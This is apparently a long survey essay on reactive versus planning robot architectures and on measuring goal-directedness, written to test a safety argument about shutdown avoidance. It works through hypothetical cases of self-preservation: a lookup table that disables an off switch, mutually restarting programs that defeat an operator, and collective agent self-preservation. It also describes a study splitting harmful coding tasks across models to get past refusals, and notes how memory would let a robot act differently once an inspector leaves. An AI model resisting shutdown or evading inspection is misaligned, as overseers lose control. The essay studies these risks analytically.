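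Gat's robot Alfred entered two events at a 1993 robot contest, and only one of them called for planning. In the first event, robots had to escape from a furnished office through whichever of three doors was open. Alfred wandered for a minute to work out where it was, then tried each door in turn until it got out. It came second without planning. In the second event, Alfred had to find a coffee pot in a maze and deliver it. It had a full map but wasn't told where it was starting. Alfred followed a wall and recorded its turns while its planner searched the map for a place that matched them. Once only one place matched, the planner worked out paths to the places where the pot might be. Alfred had no sensor for coffee pots, so somebody had to tell it when it was near one. Alfred was the only robot to complete the event.

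Both of the planner's searches were exhaustive, which was feasible only because the maze was small. Gat calls this part of the program "trivial and uninteresting" by the standards of AI, and means it as praise for the layers underneath. This detail also matters for safety, because Alfred looked ahead only along the corridors of one maze.

Brooks was unimpressed by robots that put a reasoning system on top of a reactive one. He thought they performed a little better and slightly extended the reasoning system's limits. Even so, in 1998 Gat described the three-layer version of this design as the de facto standard.

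### Hierarchy came back more reliably than planning

Around 2000, Bryson compared four families of designs: behaviour-based systems, layered systems, belief-desire-intention systems, and two general theories of cognition (Soar and ACT-R). She assumed that features which survive long use in real systems are probably useful, and looked for changes the families had in common. She admits that this method can mislead, because a useless feature can spread if it belongs to a popular architecture.

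Bryson concluded that an agent which is both responsive and capable of complex tasks needs modules, an explicit way of ordering its actions through hierarchy and sequence, and a parallel system that detects important changes in its surroundings. Behaviour-based robots had modules from the start but lacked the ordering.

The best evidence on ordering comes from a dispute about a design by Pattie Maes. Maes believed that hierarchy would create a bottleneck and make an agent too slow to react. In her design, activation spread through a network of possible actions, and the agent performed any action whose activation crossed a threshold. Toby Tyrrell tested the design in a simulated world, where a small animal had to eat, keep warm, sleep at home at night, avoid two kinds of predator and mate as often as it could. Each simulation lasted up to ten days, with thousands of decisions a day. Every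 hierarchical design Tyrrell tried did substantially better than Maes's. Her agent tended to dither because the network could not reliably make the steps of one course of action follow each other. The network was even biased against the last step, which achieved the goal, because that step usually had fewer sources of activation.

Soar and ACT-R started out differently but changed in the same direction. Once Soar was working in a changing world, its developers had to let programmers specify sequences of events explicitly. ACT-R's developers had left out a hierarchical way of focusing attention, but restored it when they tried to model people doing mathematics.

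This supports the sceptical view only in part. Hierarchy and sequence give some component more control over the whole system, so they reduce decentralization. But a robot can follow a fixed sequence such as "find the door, go through it, turn left" without predicting or comparing futures, as long as somebody wrote the sequence beforehand. Bryson also had reservations about putting a planner in charge. She notes that users of 3T, the leading three-layer system of the time, had finished a number of projects with only the lower two layers, and she recommends choosing among ready-made plans as the main way of selecting actions.

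The demand for more capable robots therefore brought back a timer in Herbert, a sequencer in later robots, and real lookahead over a small map in Toto and Alfred. Timers and sequencers make a robot more persistent and better organized. Only lookahead lets it discover a course of action that nobody gave it, and Toto and Alfred had little of it.

### Robots with a fast and a slow system

Recent humanoid robots have a similar division of labour, with learned models in place of hand-written layers. In February 2025, the American company Figure showed Helix, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. Figure's *Helix* describes a "System 1, System 2" design, named after the psychology of fast and slow thinking. According to Curiosity, an online guide to AI models, a slow vision-language planner works with a fast controller that runs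 200 times a second and moves the robot's upper body.

Tooth's users had to rewrite its program to change its job. Figure's main selling point for Helix is its claim that users can specify a skill on the fly in a sentence of ordinary language, when teaching such a skill once took hundreds of demonstrations.

The successor, Helix 02, controls the whole body, including the legs. eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* (2026) reports that it can walk, handle objects and keep its balance continuously without human input. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* divides the work among three systems:

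| System | Update rate | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System 2 | slow | interprets scenes and language, puts behaviours in order |
| System 1 | 200 hertz | turns perception into target positions for the joints of the whole body |
| System 0 | 1,000 hertz | handles balance, contact and coordination |

System 0 therefore runs five times for every new set of targets from System 1. If the robot's foot slips, System 0 can start correcting within a few milliseconds, long before System 2 has decided what to do next. Gat gave the same reason for keeping planning out of the controller, arguing that nobody could build a planner fast enough to run there in realistic surroundings.

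Helix 02 differs from the three-layer robots in two ways. Alfred's sequencer put behaviours in order, whereas in Helix 02 the system that reasons about goals also does this. That system can also consider far more than Alfred's planner, which could consider only paths through a maze. The argument for shutdown avoidance requires the robot's model to include its own future, and a model that can interpret everyday scenes and open-ended instructions comes much closer to this than a map of corridors does.

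Figure's description doesn't make clear whether System 2 compares predicted outcomes or mostly picks a familiar routine that suits the instruction. If it mostly picks routines, it would be closer to Gat's sequencer than to his planner. But in either case one component decides what the whole body should do, and a developer could add longer-range planning there without changing the fast systems below it.

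### What robot vacuum cleaners add

The history is good evidence that robot builders face pressure to add planning, but much weaker evidence that useful robots must plan. Three groups added planners to reactive robots at about the same time, and a company selling humanoids in the 2020s puts a slow reasoning system on top of fast controllers. Gat says the rules of the three-layer design come from experience with robots and their surroundings, not from any fundamental theory. Engineers gave up on purely reactive designs when extending them took more effort and cost than extending the alternatives. With better tools, or a strong enough reason to avoid planning, engineers might have taken these designs further.

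Some reactive robots sold very well. In 2002 iRobot, which Brooks had co-founded, released the Roomba, a vacuum cleaner that covered the floor by spiralling, following walls and turning away from whatever it bumped into. It had no map and no planner, and it sold in the millions. The Roomba is not a clear counterexample to Kirsh's expectation that any plausible household robot would need symbolic representations at least some of the time, because he was thinking of robots that could make a snack, and he had included vacuuming among the skills that Brooks's approach was meant to cover. Cleaning a floor is a lot like doing a jigsaw, because each clean patch stays more or less clean whatever the robot does next, and going over it twice only wastes a little battery.

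iRobot's earlier Roombas worked without maps, and cheaper ones without them stayed on sale, but in 2015 the company added a map to its top Roomba because it made cleaning faster and more thorough. The robot used a camera to work out where it was, so it could clean in rows and return to where it had left off after recharging. A defender of reactive designs has to expect developers to add planning wherever it gives even a modest advantage, unless buyers, developers or regulators have some reason to refuse it. How much safety is lost each time depends on what the robot's new internal model covers, and the Roomba's map covered the floor but not the owner or the off switch.

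## The view that decentralization relocates goals

The early Roombas contained no representation of a clean floor. They cleaned floors because iRobot's engineers wanted clean floors and chose reactions that would produce them. According to the third view of reactive architectures, removing a goal from every component usually moves it to the designer's choices, a training process, the surroundings or a whole group of machines. The goal still shapes what the system does, but inspecting the components will not reveal it.

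### Goals outside the components

Software still gets its goals largely from the people who make it. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) states that no software agent yet sets its own goals without some overall goal from its developers. Herbert's rules for doorways are an older example, since they make sense only as a way of getting a can home, which was Connell's purpose.

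A training process can supply a goal without anyone choosing the individual reactions. In actor-critic learning, a common way of training a system by reward, an "actor" picks the actions that a "critic" rates highly, and the critic is trained only to predict rewards accurately. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) points out that neither part is maximizing the reward, but the two together act as though they were.

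A system's surroundings can also direct it toward a goal, as when the can in Herbert's hand switched the robot to its homeward rules. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe how this might happen among AI agents on the internet. Colluding agents could shape a shared reputation system in their own favour. Newcomers that rely on the system would then help maintain the arrangement, even after the original agents had left. Reid and colleagues say that nobody has yet observed agents capturing shared infrastructure at scale.

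*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that groups of agents could develop dangerous goals or capabilities that nobody could attribute to any one member. One of its examples is self-preservation. A single agent might show no sign of it, while several agents that had come to rely on each other might act to keep the whole group running.

Very simple programs could do this too. Suppose an engineer who wants a reliable service writes three programs. A restarts B whenever B stops responding, B does the same for C, and C for A. An operator who switches off B will find it running again a moment later. None of the programs has a rule about its own survival or looks ahead, but the group will keep running unless someone stops all three at nearly the same time.

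There is better evidence that capabilities can arise from combining systems than that goals can. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Jones and colleagues split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker one that didn't. Each model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3% of the time, and together they produced it 43% of the time. So parts that look safe separately can be unsafe together. But here a person had the goal and divided up the work. Hammond and colleagues describe collective self-preservation as a possibility that no one had observed in advanced AI.

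### Kelly's bargain

Kevin Kelly made an earlier and more cheerful version of the argument in *Out of Control* (1994), a book about beehives, markets, robots and other systems with nobody in charge. At one extreme he puts the clock, which runs through a sequence of steps, and at the other the swarm, whose many members each react to local conditions by their own rules. Swarms adapt to new conditions, survive the loss of parts and produce novelty, but they are wasteful, slow to start, and hard to control, predict or understand.

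Kelly thinks the benefits and drawbacks of swarms come from the same source, so an engineer can't have one without the other. In his view, people can guide a swarm only as a shepherd guides a flock, by using tendencies it already has. "Wherever the word 'emergent' appears," he writes, "there disappears human control." As a rule of thumb, he recommends clock-like designs for jobs that demand control and swarm-like designs for jobs that demand adaptability. He expected people to give up some of autonomous robots' adaptability to keep them under human control.

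Kelly also thought that something like a self could arise from a feedback loop. In a later chapter of *Out of Control*, he says that a furnace with a thermostat has a minimal self, though not an ego. He describes automation as an irreversible transfer of control from people to such selves. He welcomes this transfer, but a safety researcher could accept most of his description and find it alarming.

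In *Still Out of Control* (2021, updated May 2026), a post on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly regrets the title of his book *Out of Control* but finds nothing in it to retract. He calls neural networks the prime example of a decentralized, emergent system. If he is right, decentralization can't be much of a safeguard by itself, because the AI systems that most worry safety researchers are neural networks.

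However, Kelly argues mostly by analogy, and his idea of a self is too vague to settle whether a goal has moved or disappeared. The answer depends on what counts as having a goal.

### Three tests on a light-seeking robot

A small robot might have two light sensors at the front and a wheel on each side. A wire runs from the left sensor to the right wheel, and another from the right sensor to the left wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster the connected wheel turns. The robot has no memory and no other controls. If there is a lamp on the left, the right wheel turns faster and the robot swings left, towards the lamp.

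One test is to look inside the robot for a stored goal. Allen's top layer would pass, but the light-seeking robot fails because it contains only two crossed wires. Finding a stored goal is useful because an investigator can learn from it what the machine is aiming at. Failing to find one is much less informative, since the crossed wires steer the robot toward the light as a stored goal would. If someone uncrossed them, the robot would turn away from the light.

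Another test is whether assuming a goal helps to predict what the robot does. This idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned it into a number called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. The calculation starts with a guess at the goal, in the form of a utility function *U*. Something pursuing *U* might be good or bad at it, so the method considers every level of success that is possible. For each level, it takes the most random policy that would achieve it, where a policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Choosing the most random one avoids assuming anything about the system apart from its goal and its competence. The method then finds which of these model policies best predicts the real behaviour, and measures how much better it does than a guess that treats all actions as equally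 likely:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's actual policy, $\Pi_U$ is the set of model policies, *D* runs over the system's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

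MacDermott and colleagues work through the case of a mouse looking for cheese, and their numbers fit the robot equally well. Suppose the lamp is on the left or the right with equal probability, and the robot makes a single turn. Let *U* be +1 if it ends up at the lamp and −1 if it doesn't. Each model policy turns towards the lamp with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta}+e^{-\beta}},$$

where a higher $\beta$ means greater competence. If noisy sensors make the real robot turn the right way 80% of the time, the best model has $\beta = \log 2$, which gives exactly 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50. Blind guessing scores log ½, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19. A robot that always turned towards the lamp would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and one that turned at random would score 0.

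A robot that always turned *away* from the lamp would also score 0.69, because MEG measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whether the robot does very well or very badly. This also explains why a perfect agent's score fell in one of MacDermott and colleagues' experiments, where an agent in a small simulated world had to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score dropped from 37.8 to 18.9. Many policies succeed at an easy task, so success is weaker evidence of what the agent is directed at.

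*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents more strictly, as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. In the paper's example, a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the water, but it wouldn't adapt to a wider pipe, so it is not an agent.

To try this on the robot, someone could swap the connections at the motors, so that each wheel receives the other's signal. The robot would then keep turning away from the lamp until its battery ran out, and so would fail the test. Moving the lamp would not be a fair substitute, because that changes what the robot senses but not the effects of its actions.

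In Kenton and colleagues' formal version, each variable, such as the robot's turn or its position, has a second variable that sets how it depends on the others. The experimenter changes how turns affect position and gives the system a chance to learn about the change, usually over many trials. If the rule linking the lamp to the turn also changes, the system may be an agent, because what its actions do has influenced how it chooses them.

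The three tests can disagree in several ways:

| System | Stored goal? | Does a goal predict its behaviour? | Would it adapt if its actions had different effects? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robot with two crossed wires | no | yes | no |
| Robot that stores the lamp's position, but whose steering fault makes it turn at random | yes | no | no |
| Robot that rewires itself by trial and error to get more light | yes, as a standard of success | yes | yes |
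| Robot with two crossed wires, together with its builders | yes, in the builders | yes | yes |

The last row follows from Kenton and colleagues' point about thermostats. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built a different one if they had known. The thermostat is therefore an agent only when considered together with the process that created it.

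### Reflexes that nobody designed

Suppose nobody chose to cross the wires. An engineer builds a thousand robots with random wiring and puts them in a room where the lamps charge their batteries. Every night the engineer throws away the robots whose batteries have run flat and copies the others with small changes. After enough nights, nearly all the robots will have crossed wires.

Inspecting one of these robots would reveal neither charging nor light as an aim. MEG would be equally high for reaching lamps and for staying charged, because in that room the two always go together. If the engineer swapped the motor connections on all the robots, most of them would run flat, and uncrossed wires would become the norm. Each robot would therefore fail Kenton and colleagues' test, but the nightly routine as a whole would pass. Kenton and colleagues say that most policies trained by reward are in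 the same position once training has ended, and conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that creates them.

This is the most precise form of the claim that goals relocate. It implies that the reflexes will not find a way around a new obstacle once the training that shaped them has stopped, but that the reflexes and training together may well find one if developers keep retraining the system on fresh data.

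Kenton and colleagues discuss such a case, in which a content recommender might learn to push people towards extreme views because people with extreme views click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues had proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks a model of the user predicts, so that it would gain nothing by changing the actual user. But developers usually build such models from records of past users. If recommendations began to change people's opinions in a different way, the records would change, then the model, and then the policy trained on it. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the whole arrangement still influences opinions in a goal-directed way, although its designers chose the reward to prevent that.

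Fixed training also guarantees less in a system that has a memory. Reid and colleagues describe agents built on language models as working in a loop of planning, acting and observing the result, so an agent can try a different strategy when the first one fails. The underlying network may not change during this. If someone swapped the effects of two commands, such an agent could probably work out what had happened and use each in place of the other, but a robot with two wires could not.

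### Whether anyone can measure a goal

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) takes much the same view of goals as Brooks took of intelligence, and argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

Rajcic and Søgaard find several faults in measures based on behaviour. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it turns, random movement looks the same as perfect pursuit of the black hole. MEG gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome, but they reply that this may depend on how someone sets up the model. Goals also come at many levels of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and might want it now or tomorrow. Similarly, the light-seeking robot might be directed at light, at warmth or at one particular lamp. And if two mice are watching each other, each one's best move depends on the other's.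 Game theory can handle this, but the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

They think looking inside the system works no better. Different systems can be directed at the same thing in very different ways, and part of the goal may lie outside the system, as when a mouse searches only for something yellow and so finds cheese. To test the internal approach, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to tell which task a network had learned from its raw weights. These classifiers did no better than chance.

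Rajcic and Søgaard suggest putting AI agents into realistic simulations with other agents. Researchers could observe whether a pattern of behaviour persists, how it responds to norms and what happens when someone intervenes, without first deciding what goals the agents have. They take encouragement from a study of mice whose brain cells tracked progress through a task instead of representing a particular goal. They acknowledge that people may use AI agents differently in future, which could make today's simulations irrelevant.

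Their experiment only weakly supports such a general conclusion. The networks sorted points into classes and never acted on anything, so they probably had no goals in the sense that matters here. The failure also concerns only raw weights, and running each network on sample points would probably have shown which task it had learned.

The best reply to the larger argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice of variables without being arbitrary. Speed, for example, depends on a frame of reference, but accident investigators can still measure it. MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG measures the evidence of goal-directedness that a chosen set of variables provides. Two researchers who agree on the variables and the environment should get the same score. In safety work, one variable is often an obvious choice, such as whether the operators can still switch the system off.

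Experiments can usually settle questions about the level of detail, too. To test whether the robot is directed at light or warmth, someone can put a cold lamp on one side of the room and a heater on the other. If no feasible experiment could separate two descriptions of its goal, the difference is unlikely to matter for safety. Trivial goals, such as valuing all outcomes equally, are also easy to exclude. They are useless for predicting behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues add the requirement that an agent's behaviour vary with its circumstances.

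Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this kind of reply. They accept that the measures can be useful in practice, provided that people state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

Two of their points still stand. First, calculating anything about agents that respond to each other is hardest for groups, where the relocation view most needs a measure. Second, somebody has to think of the right variable to measure. MacDermott and colleagues admit that a policy strongly directed at something nobody measured can get a misleadingly low score. The same problem arises in simulation, where an observer who never thinks to check the power switch could miss the pattern.

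### Which test matters for danger

The three programs that restart each other have fixed rules and no lookahead. If someone changed the restart command to delete a program instead, each would keep issuing it, so they fail Kenton and colleagues' test. An operator would still have trouble shutting them down. By assuming that the group is directed at staying on, the operator could predict what happens each time they stop one of the programs. That behavior is enough to make the group a nuisance, or a danger if the service were doing harm.

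A system can also hurt people without having any goal that involves them. The light-seeking robot would drive into a person standing in front of the lamp, and no one could predict the collision by measuring its goals.

For harm that comes from persistence, it is most useful to ask whether a dangerous outcome predicts the system's behaviour across the circumstances it is likely to meet. Kenton and colleagues' test is more informative about what happens after people try to fix the problem. Once the operator works out that all three programs have to be stopped together, the programs cannot get around that fix. A system that adapted to the new effects of its actions might, and the operator would have to keep finding new fixes.

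## How far ahead a reactive controller can act

Fixed rules can cover a much wider range of situations than Brooks's robots or the three restarting programs would suggest, which weakens the safety argument. In a large class of problems, a controller with no memory and no ability to predict can do as well as the best possible planner, however distant the rewards are.

Mathematicians call these problems Markov decision processes. At each step the agent is in some state *s* and picks an action *a*. It receives a reward *R(s, a)* and moves to a new state *s′* with a probability *P(s′ | s, a)* that depends only on the present state and the action. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Write *V\*(s)* for the largest total of discounted reward that the agent can expect from *s* onwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

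$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

The agent's route to *s* doesn't appear in the equation, so remembering it wouldn't help. An agent that can observe its state needs only a table with one action for each state, which can be any action that achieves the maximum. *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) starts from the standard result that every such problem with finitely many states has an optimal policy of this kind.

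### A corridor with two rewards

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Entering cell 0 earns a reward of 1, entering cell 5 earns 10, and either one ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. From cell 1, one step left earns 1 immediately. Reaching cell 5 takes four steps, so its reward is discounted three times and is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29. The best table therefore has "right" as its entry for every cell from 1 to 4.

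A robot with this table walks away from a reward next to it to reach a larger one at the far end. The robot looks patient, even though its controller only reads the cell number and moves right, which makes it simpler than any of Brooks's controllers.

The foresight lies in how somebody computed the table. A common method is to value every cell at zero and then apply the Bellman equation to all the cells at once, over and over:

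| Round | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Best move from cell 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | left |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | 10 | left |
| 3 | 1 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | left |
| 4 | 7.29 | 8.1 | 9 | 10 | right |

Each round extends the calculation one step further ahead. The large reward spreads back from cell 5 much as distances spread through Toto's landmarks, and it takes four rounds to change the entry for cell 1. Toto did this kind of computation during its trip, but here the computation finishes before the robot moves, and the robot keeps only the last column.

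An engineer or a planning program could run this computation, and reinforcement learning can fill in the same table by trial and error. The computation is feasible for small problems, but Littman, Dean and Kaelbling argue in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* that large problems remain hard to solve quickly, even with methods that are efficient in theory.

The table stops being optimal when the world changes enough. If the reward in cell 5 falls from 10 to 2, going right from cell 1 is still worth 1.46, so the old reflex is still correct. It becomes wrong if that reward falls below about 1.37. If someone swaps the two rewards, the robot in cell 1 will walk away from a reward of 10 in the next cell and go the length of the corridor for a reward of 1, every time, until somebody recomputes the table. A planner told of the swap would go to the larger reward straight away.

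The same arithmetic can produce a reflex that resists shutdown. Suppose someone at cell 3 has a switch and turns the robot off half the time when it arrives. Pulling a plug in cell 2 disables the switch and takes one step. If the robot walks on from cell 2 without pulling the plug, its expected value is half of 8.1, or 4.05. If it pulls the plug first, it reaches cell 3 one step later but can no longer be turned off, so its expected value is 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29. The entry for cell 2, when the plug is in, is therefore "pull the plug".

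The controller prevents its own shutdown, as Omohundro's chess robot would, but without any thinking. It has no goal, no model of consequences and no concept of being off, yet it disables the switch on its way to the reward. Premise 1 of the safety argument, that all three are necessary, therefore fails here for a goal that a safety researcher would care about.

But the table can contain this entry only if whatever produced it took account of the switch. An engineer whose description of the corridor left out the plug could not have written the entry by accident, but training by reward could produce it if the robot trained in the real corridor with the real switch and sometimes happened to pull the plug. Anyone could find and delete the entry in a table this short, but real controllers have to cover far more situations.

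### Too many situations for a table

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether robots could run on tables like this. In *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, Schoppers (1987) proposed that a planning program should produce a "universal plan", which sets out in advance how to react to every situation the program could anticipate, including sabotage. The plan doesn't commit the robot to one course of events, because which part the robot carries out depends on what happens.

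Ginsberg objected in *Universal Planning* (1989) that such plans would be far too big. A robot with *n* sensors that each read 0 or 1 can face 2ⁿ situations if every combination of readings is possible. Thirty sensors give 1,073,741,824 situations, and each needs its own entry in the plan.

A robot might store the plan more compactly, as an electronic circuit that computes the right action from the readings. Ginsberg shows by counting that this usually doesn't help much. If the only decision is whether to act or not, there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ different universal plans. There are at most

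$$16^g\,(g+n)^{2g+1}$$

different circuits with *g* gates, because each gate is one of 16 types and each input has *g* + *n* places to come from. Small circuits are too few to cover all the plans, so most plans need a circuit whose size grows exponentially with the number of sensors.

For 30 sensors the formula gives about 20 million gates, which a modern chip can handle. But a camera with just ten by ten black-or-white pixels has 100 binary sensors, which would require about 7 × 10²⁷ gates. Faster hardware raises the feasible number of sensors by only a few.

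Ginsberg thought that real decisions would often need this much detail. In an example borrowed from Schoppers, someone is stacking blocks while a baby keeps moving them. After a few rounds, Ginsberg says, he would probably try something new, perhaps carrying two blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. His choice would depend on many details, including whose baby it was.

Locking the baby in the bathroom is the kind of solution that worries safety researchers, since it removes a person who keeps interfering with the goal. A robot with a table would do this only if its maker, or the process that made the table, had already found that move. Ginsberg concludes that an agent must either replan when something sufficiently unexpected happens or have its abilities "permanently limited by design decisions". He meant this as a criticism, but someone who wants reactive robots for safety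 would see that limit as the reason to build them.

How tight that limit is depends on how much a compact controller can cover. Chapman (1989) raised a good objection to Ginsberg's counting argument in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. The argument concerns arbitrary functions, but useful tasks have regularities that a designer can exploit. The same reasoning would make vision impossible, because a picture has so many pixels.

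To make the point, Chapman used one of Ginsberg's own examples, stacking labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". In one day he wrote Blockhead, a program that copies any stack it can see. Its central part is a circuit of only 152 gates, which works with a visual system that can place a few markers on the image and report what is under each one. When the block it needs is at the bottom of a pile, Blockhead puts one marker on that block and moves another up to the top of the pile. If the markers are in different places, it moves the top block to the table and looks again. It doesn't have to identify any of the blocks in the way.

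Blockhead solved a problem with 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways, and according to Chapman it acts correctly in all of them. The demonstration has two weaknesses. Blockhead's visual system read the blocks' positions from the simulation program instead of processing real images, and its markers are a form of memory, so it isn't purely reactive. (Chapman also rejected that label for Pengi, the larger system on which he modelled Blockhead.) Still, 152 gates is very few, and the example shows that a controller can be much smaller than the number of situations it handles would suggest.

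*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) argued that storing reactions uses more space but saves time when the robot has to act. *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (Schoppers, 1994) later measured how structure affects the size of these plans. With *N* blocks there are roughly *Nᴺ* arrangements, but the plans grew only as *N*³. For ten blocks, ignoring constant factors, that is ten billion arrangements against a plan size of a thousand. The saving comes from variables, which let a single rule such as "clear whatever is on top of the block you want" cover every block.

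Jonsson, Haslum and Bäckström (2000) observed in *Towards Efficient Universal Planning* that neither side had settled the matter formally. They proved that universal plans for planning problems in general cannot be both small and fast while also guaranteeing that the robot reaches the goal whenever it can. The proof assumes, as most specialists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy, a large family of complexity classes, doesn't collapse into a few of its lowest levels.

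Either requirement is easy to meet alone. A fast plan can be a huge table arranged for quick lookup. A small one can be a program that works out a complete shortest plan at every step, carries out the first action and discards the rest. Like the corridor robot, this program has a fixed mapping from situations to actions and keeps no memory between steps, but it chooses every action by planning. So a system that keeps no memory between steps is not necessarily reactive.

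The two sides had found some common ground by the end of the dispute. In *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989), Ginsberg distinguishes reactive plans that cover every situation from those that cover only some and mostly store the results of earlier planning. He had never objected to preparing a robot for all reasonably likely contingencies. This is a large concession for safety, because an operator reaching for the off switch is a likely contingency, so a reactive robot could be prepared for it.

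### What a robot without memory cannot do

The corridor robot could always tell which cell it was in. Most robots can't observe everything that matters, which seriously handicaps a controller without memory.

Imagine a robot at the foot of a T-shaped maze. A lamp beside the start is on the left or the right with equal probability, and it shows which end of the crossbar has a battery charger. By the time the robot reaches the junction, the lamp is out of sight and the sensors read the same in both cases. A memoryless controller must therefore behave the same way in both. If it turns left with probability *p*, it finds the charger with probability

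$$\tfrac12 p+\tfrac12(1-p)=\tfrac12,$$

so no choice of *p* does better than 50%. One bit of memory, set to record the side of the lamp, raises this to 100%.

The robot can store the bit outside itself. If it has a piece of chalk and a sensor for chalk marks, it needs only two rules. It lowers the chalk if the lamp is on the left or if there is chalk underneath it, and at the junction it turns left if there is chalk underneath it and right if there isn't. It now succeeds every time, although both rules use only the present readings. The can in Herbert's hand worked in the same way, and so do the trails that ants leave. Checking a robot for memory chips would not detect any of these forms of external memory.

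Mathematically, adding a small memory to a reactive controller is also a small change. *My Brain is Full*, a paper on controllers with limited memory, shows that a policy with *k* memory states is equivalent to a memoryless policy on a larger problem, in which each state of the world is paired with a state of the memory. With one bit of memory, the junction becomes two states, "junction after a left lamp" and "junction after a right lamp", and a simple table can give the correct turn for each.

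Without any memory, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Singh and colleagues prove this with a problem of only two states that look identical to the agent. In each state, one of two actions earns a reward *R* and moves the agent to the other state, while the other action loses *R* and leaves the agent where it is. The two actions swap roles in the other state. An agent that always takes the same action therefore earns *R* at most once and then loses *R* on every later step.

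With *R* = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are as follows:

| Agent | Expected total |
| --- | --- |
| Can tell the states apart | 10 |
| Alternates between the actions, starting with the wrong one | 8 |
| Chooses by a fair coin toss each time | 0 |
| Always takes the same action, with the best possible start | −8 |

Choosing actions by coin toss helps a lot, though randomizing never helps when the agent can observe its state. Alternating helps far more, but it requires the agent to remember its last action. Every gap in the table grows in proportion to *R*, so increasing *R* can make the loss from lacking memory arbitrarily large.

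Finding the best memoryless policy is also NP-hard (Littman, 1994), which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the problem grows. *Learning Policies with External Memory* cites this result and notes that memoryless policies often work fairly well in practice. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996) add in a survey that even the best memoryless policy can do very badly. In their example of an agent trying to reach a printer, every memoryless policy without randomness takes infinitely many steps on average.

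These limits partly support the safety argument. A robot with no memory could not avoid an action while an inspector was present and then take it an hour after they left, unless something in view indicated when to act. But this protection disappears once the robot has a little memory or a surface it can write on, and in the T-maze a designer would have an obvious reason to add one.

### Why an agent with many goals must carry a model

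The corridor robot's table works for only one goal. A different goal requires a different table, so a robot that can pursue thousands of goals needs thousands of tables or a substitute for them.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) begin *General agents contain world models* with Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an AI system could not become general by reacting alone, without ever learning how the world works.

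Their world is a Markov decision process without rewards. It has finitely many states, the agent can observe the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. More complex goals chain these in a fixed order or join several chains with "or". The *depth* of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest chain. In one of their examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

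An agent is a rule that picks an action, given a goal and the history so far. Richens and colleagues assume only that the agent is competent, and nothing about how it works or how it learned. They measure competence by a failure rate *δ*. For every goal up to depth *n*, the agent must succeed at least 1 − *δ* times as often as the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1 and the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

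Their first theorem concerns someone who can give the agent goals and observe which actions it picks. From this alone, the person can work out an estimate of every transition probability in the world. For a true probability *P*, the error of the estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For an action that works half the time (*P* = 0.5) and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the error bound is about 0.25 if the agent can handle goals of depth 10. That only places the probability between about 0.25 and 0.75. At depth 100, the bound falls to about 0.075. Competence matters less than depth here. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one still reveals the probability to within about 0.07 if it does so at depth 1,000.

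The proof relies on offering the agent a choice between two goals that cannot both come true. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and someone wants to recover this figure from a robot's behaviour. They ask the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each push, and to achieve either at most *r* openings or more than *r*. Each option requires a different first move, so the robot's first move shows which one it is pursuing.

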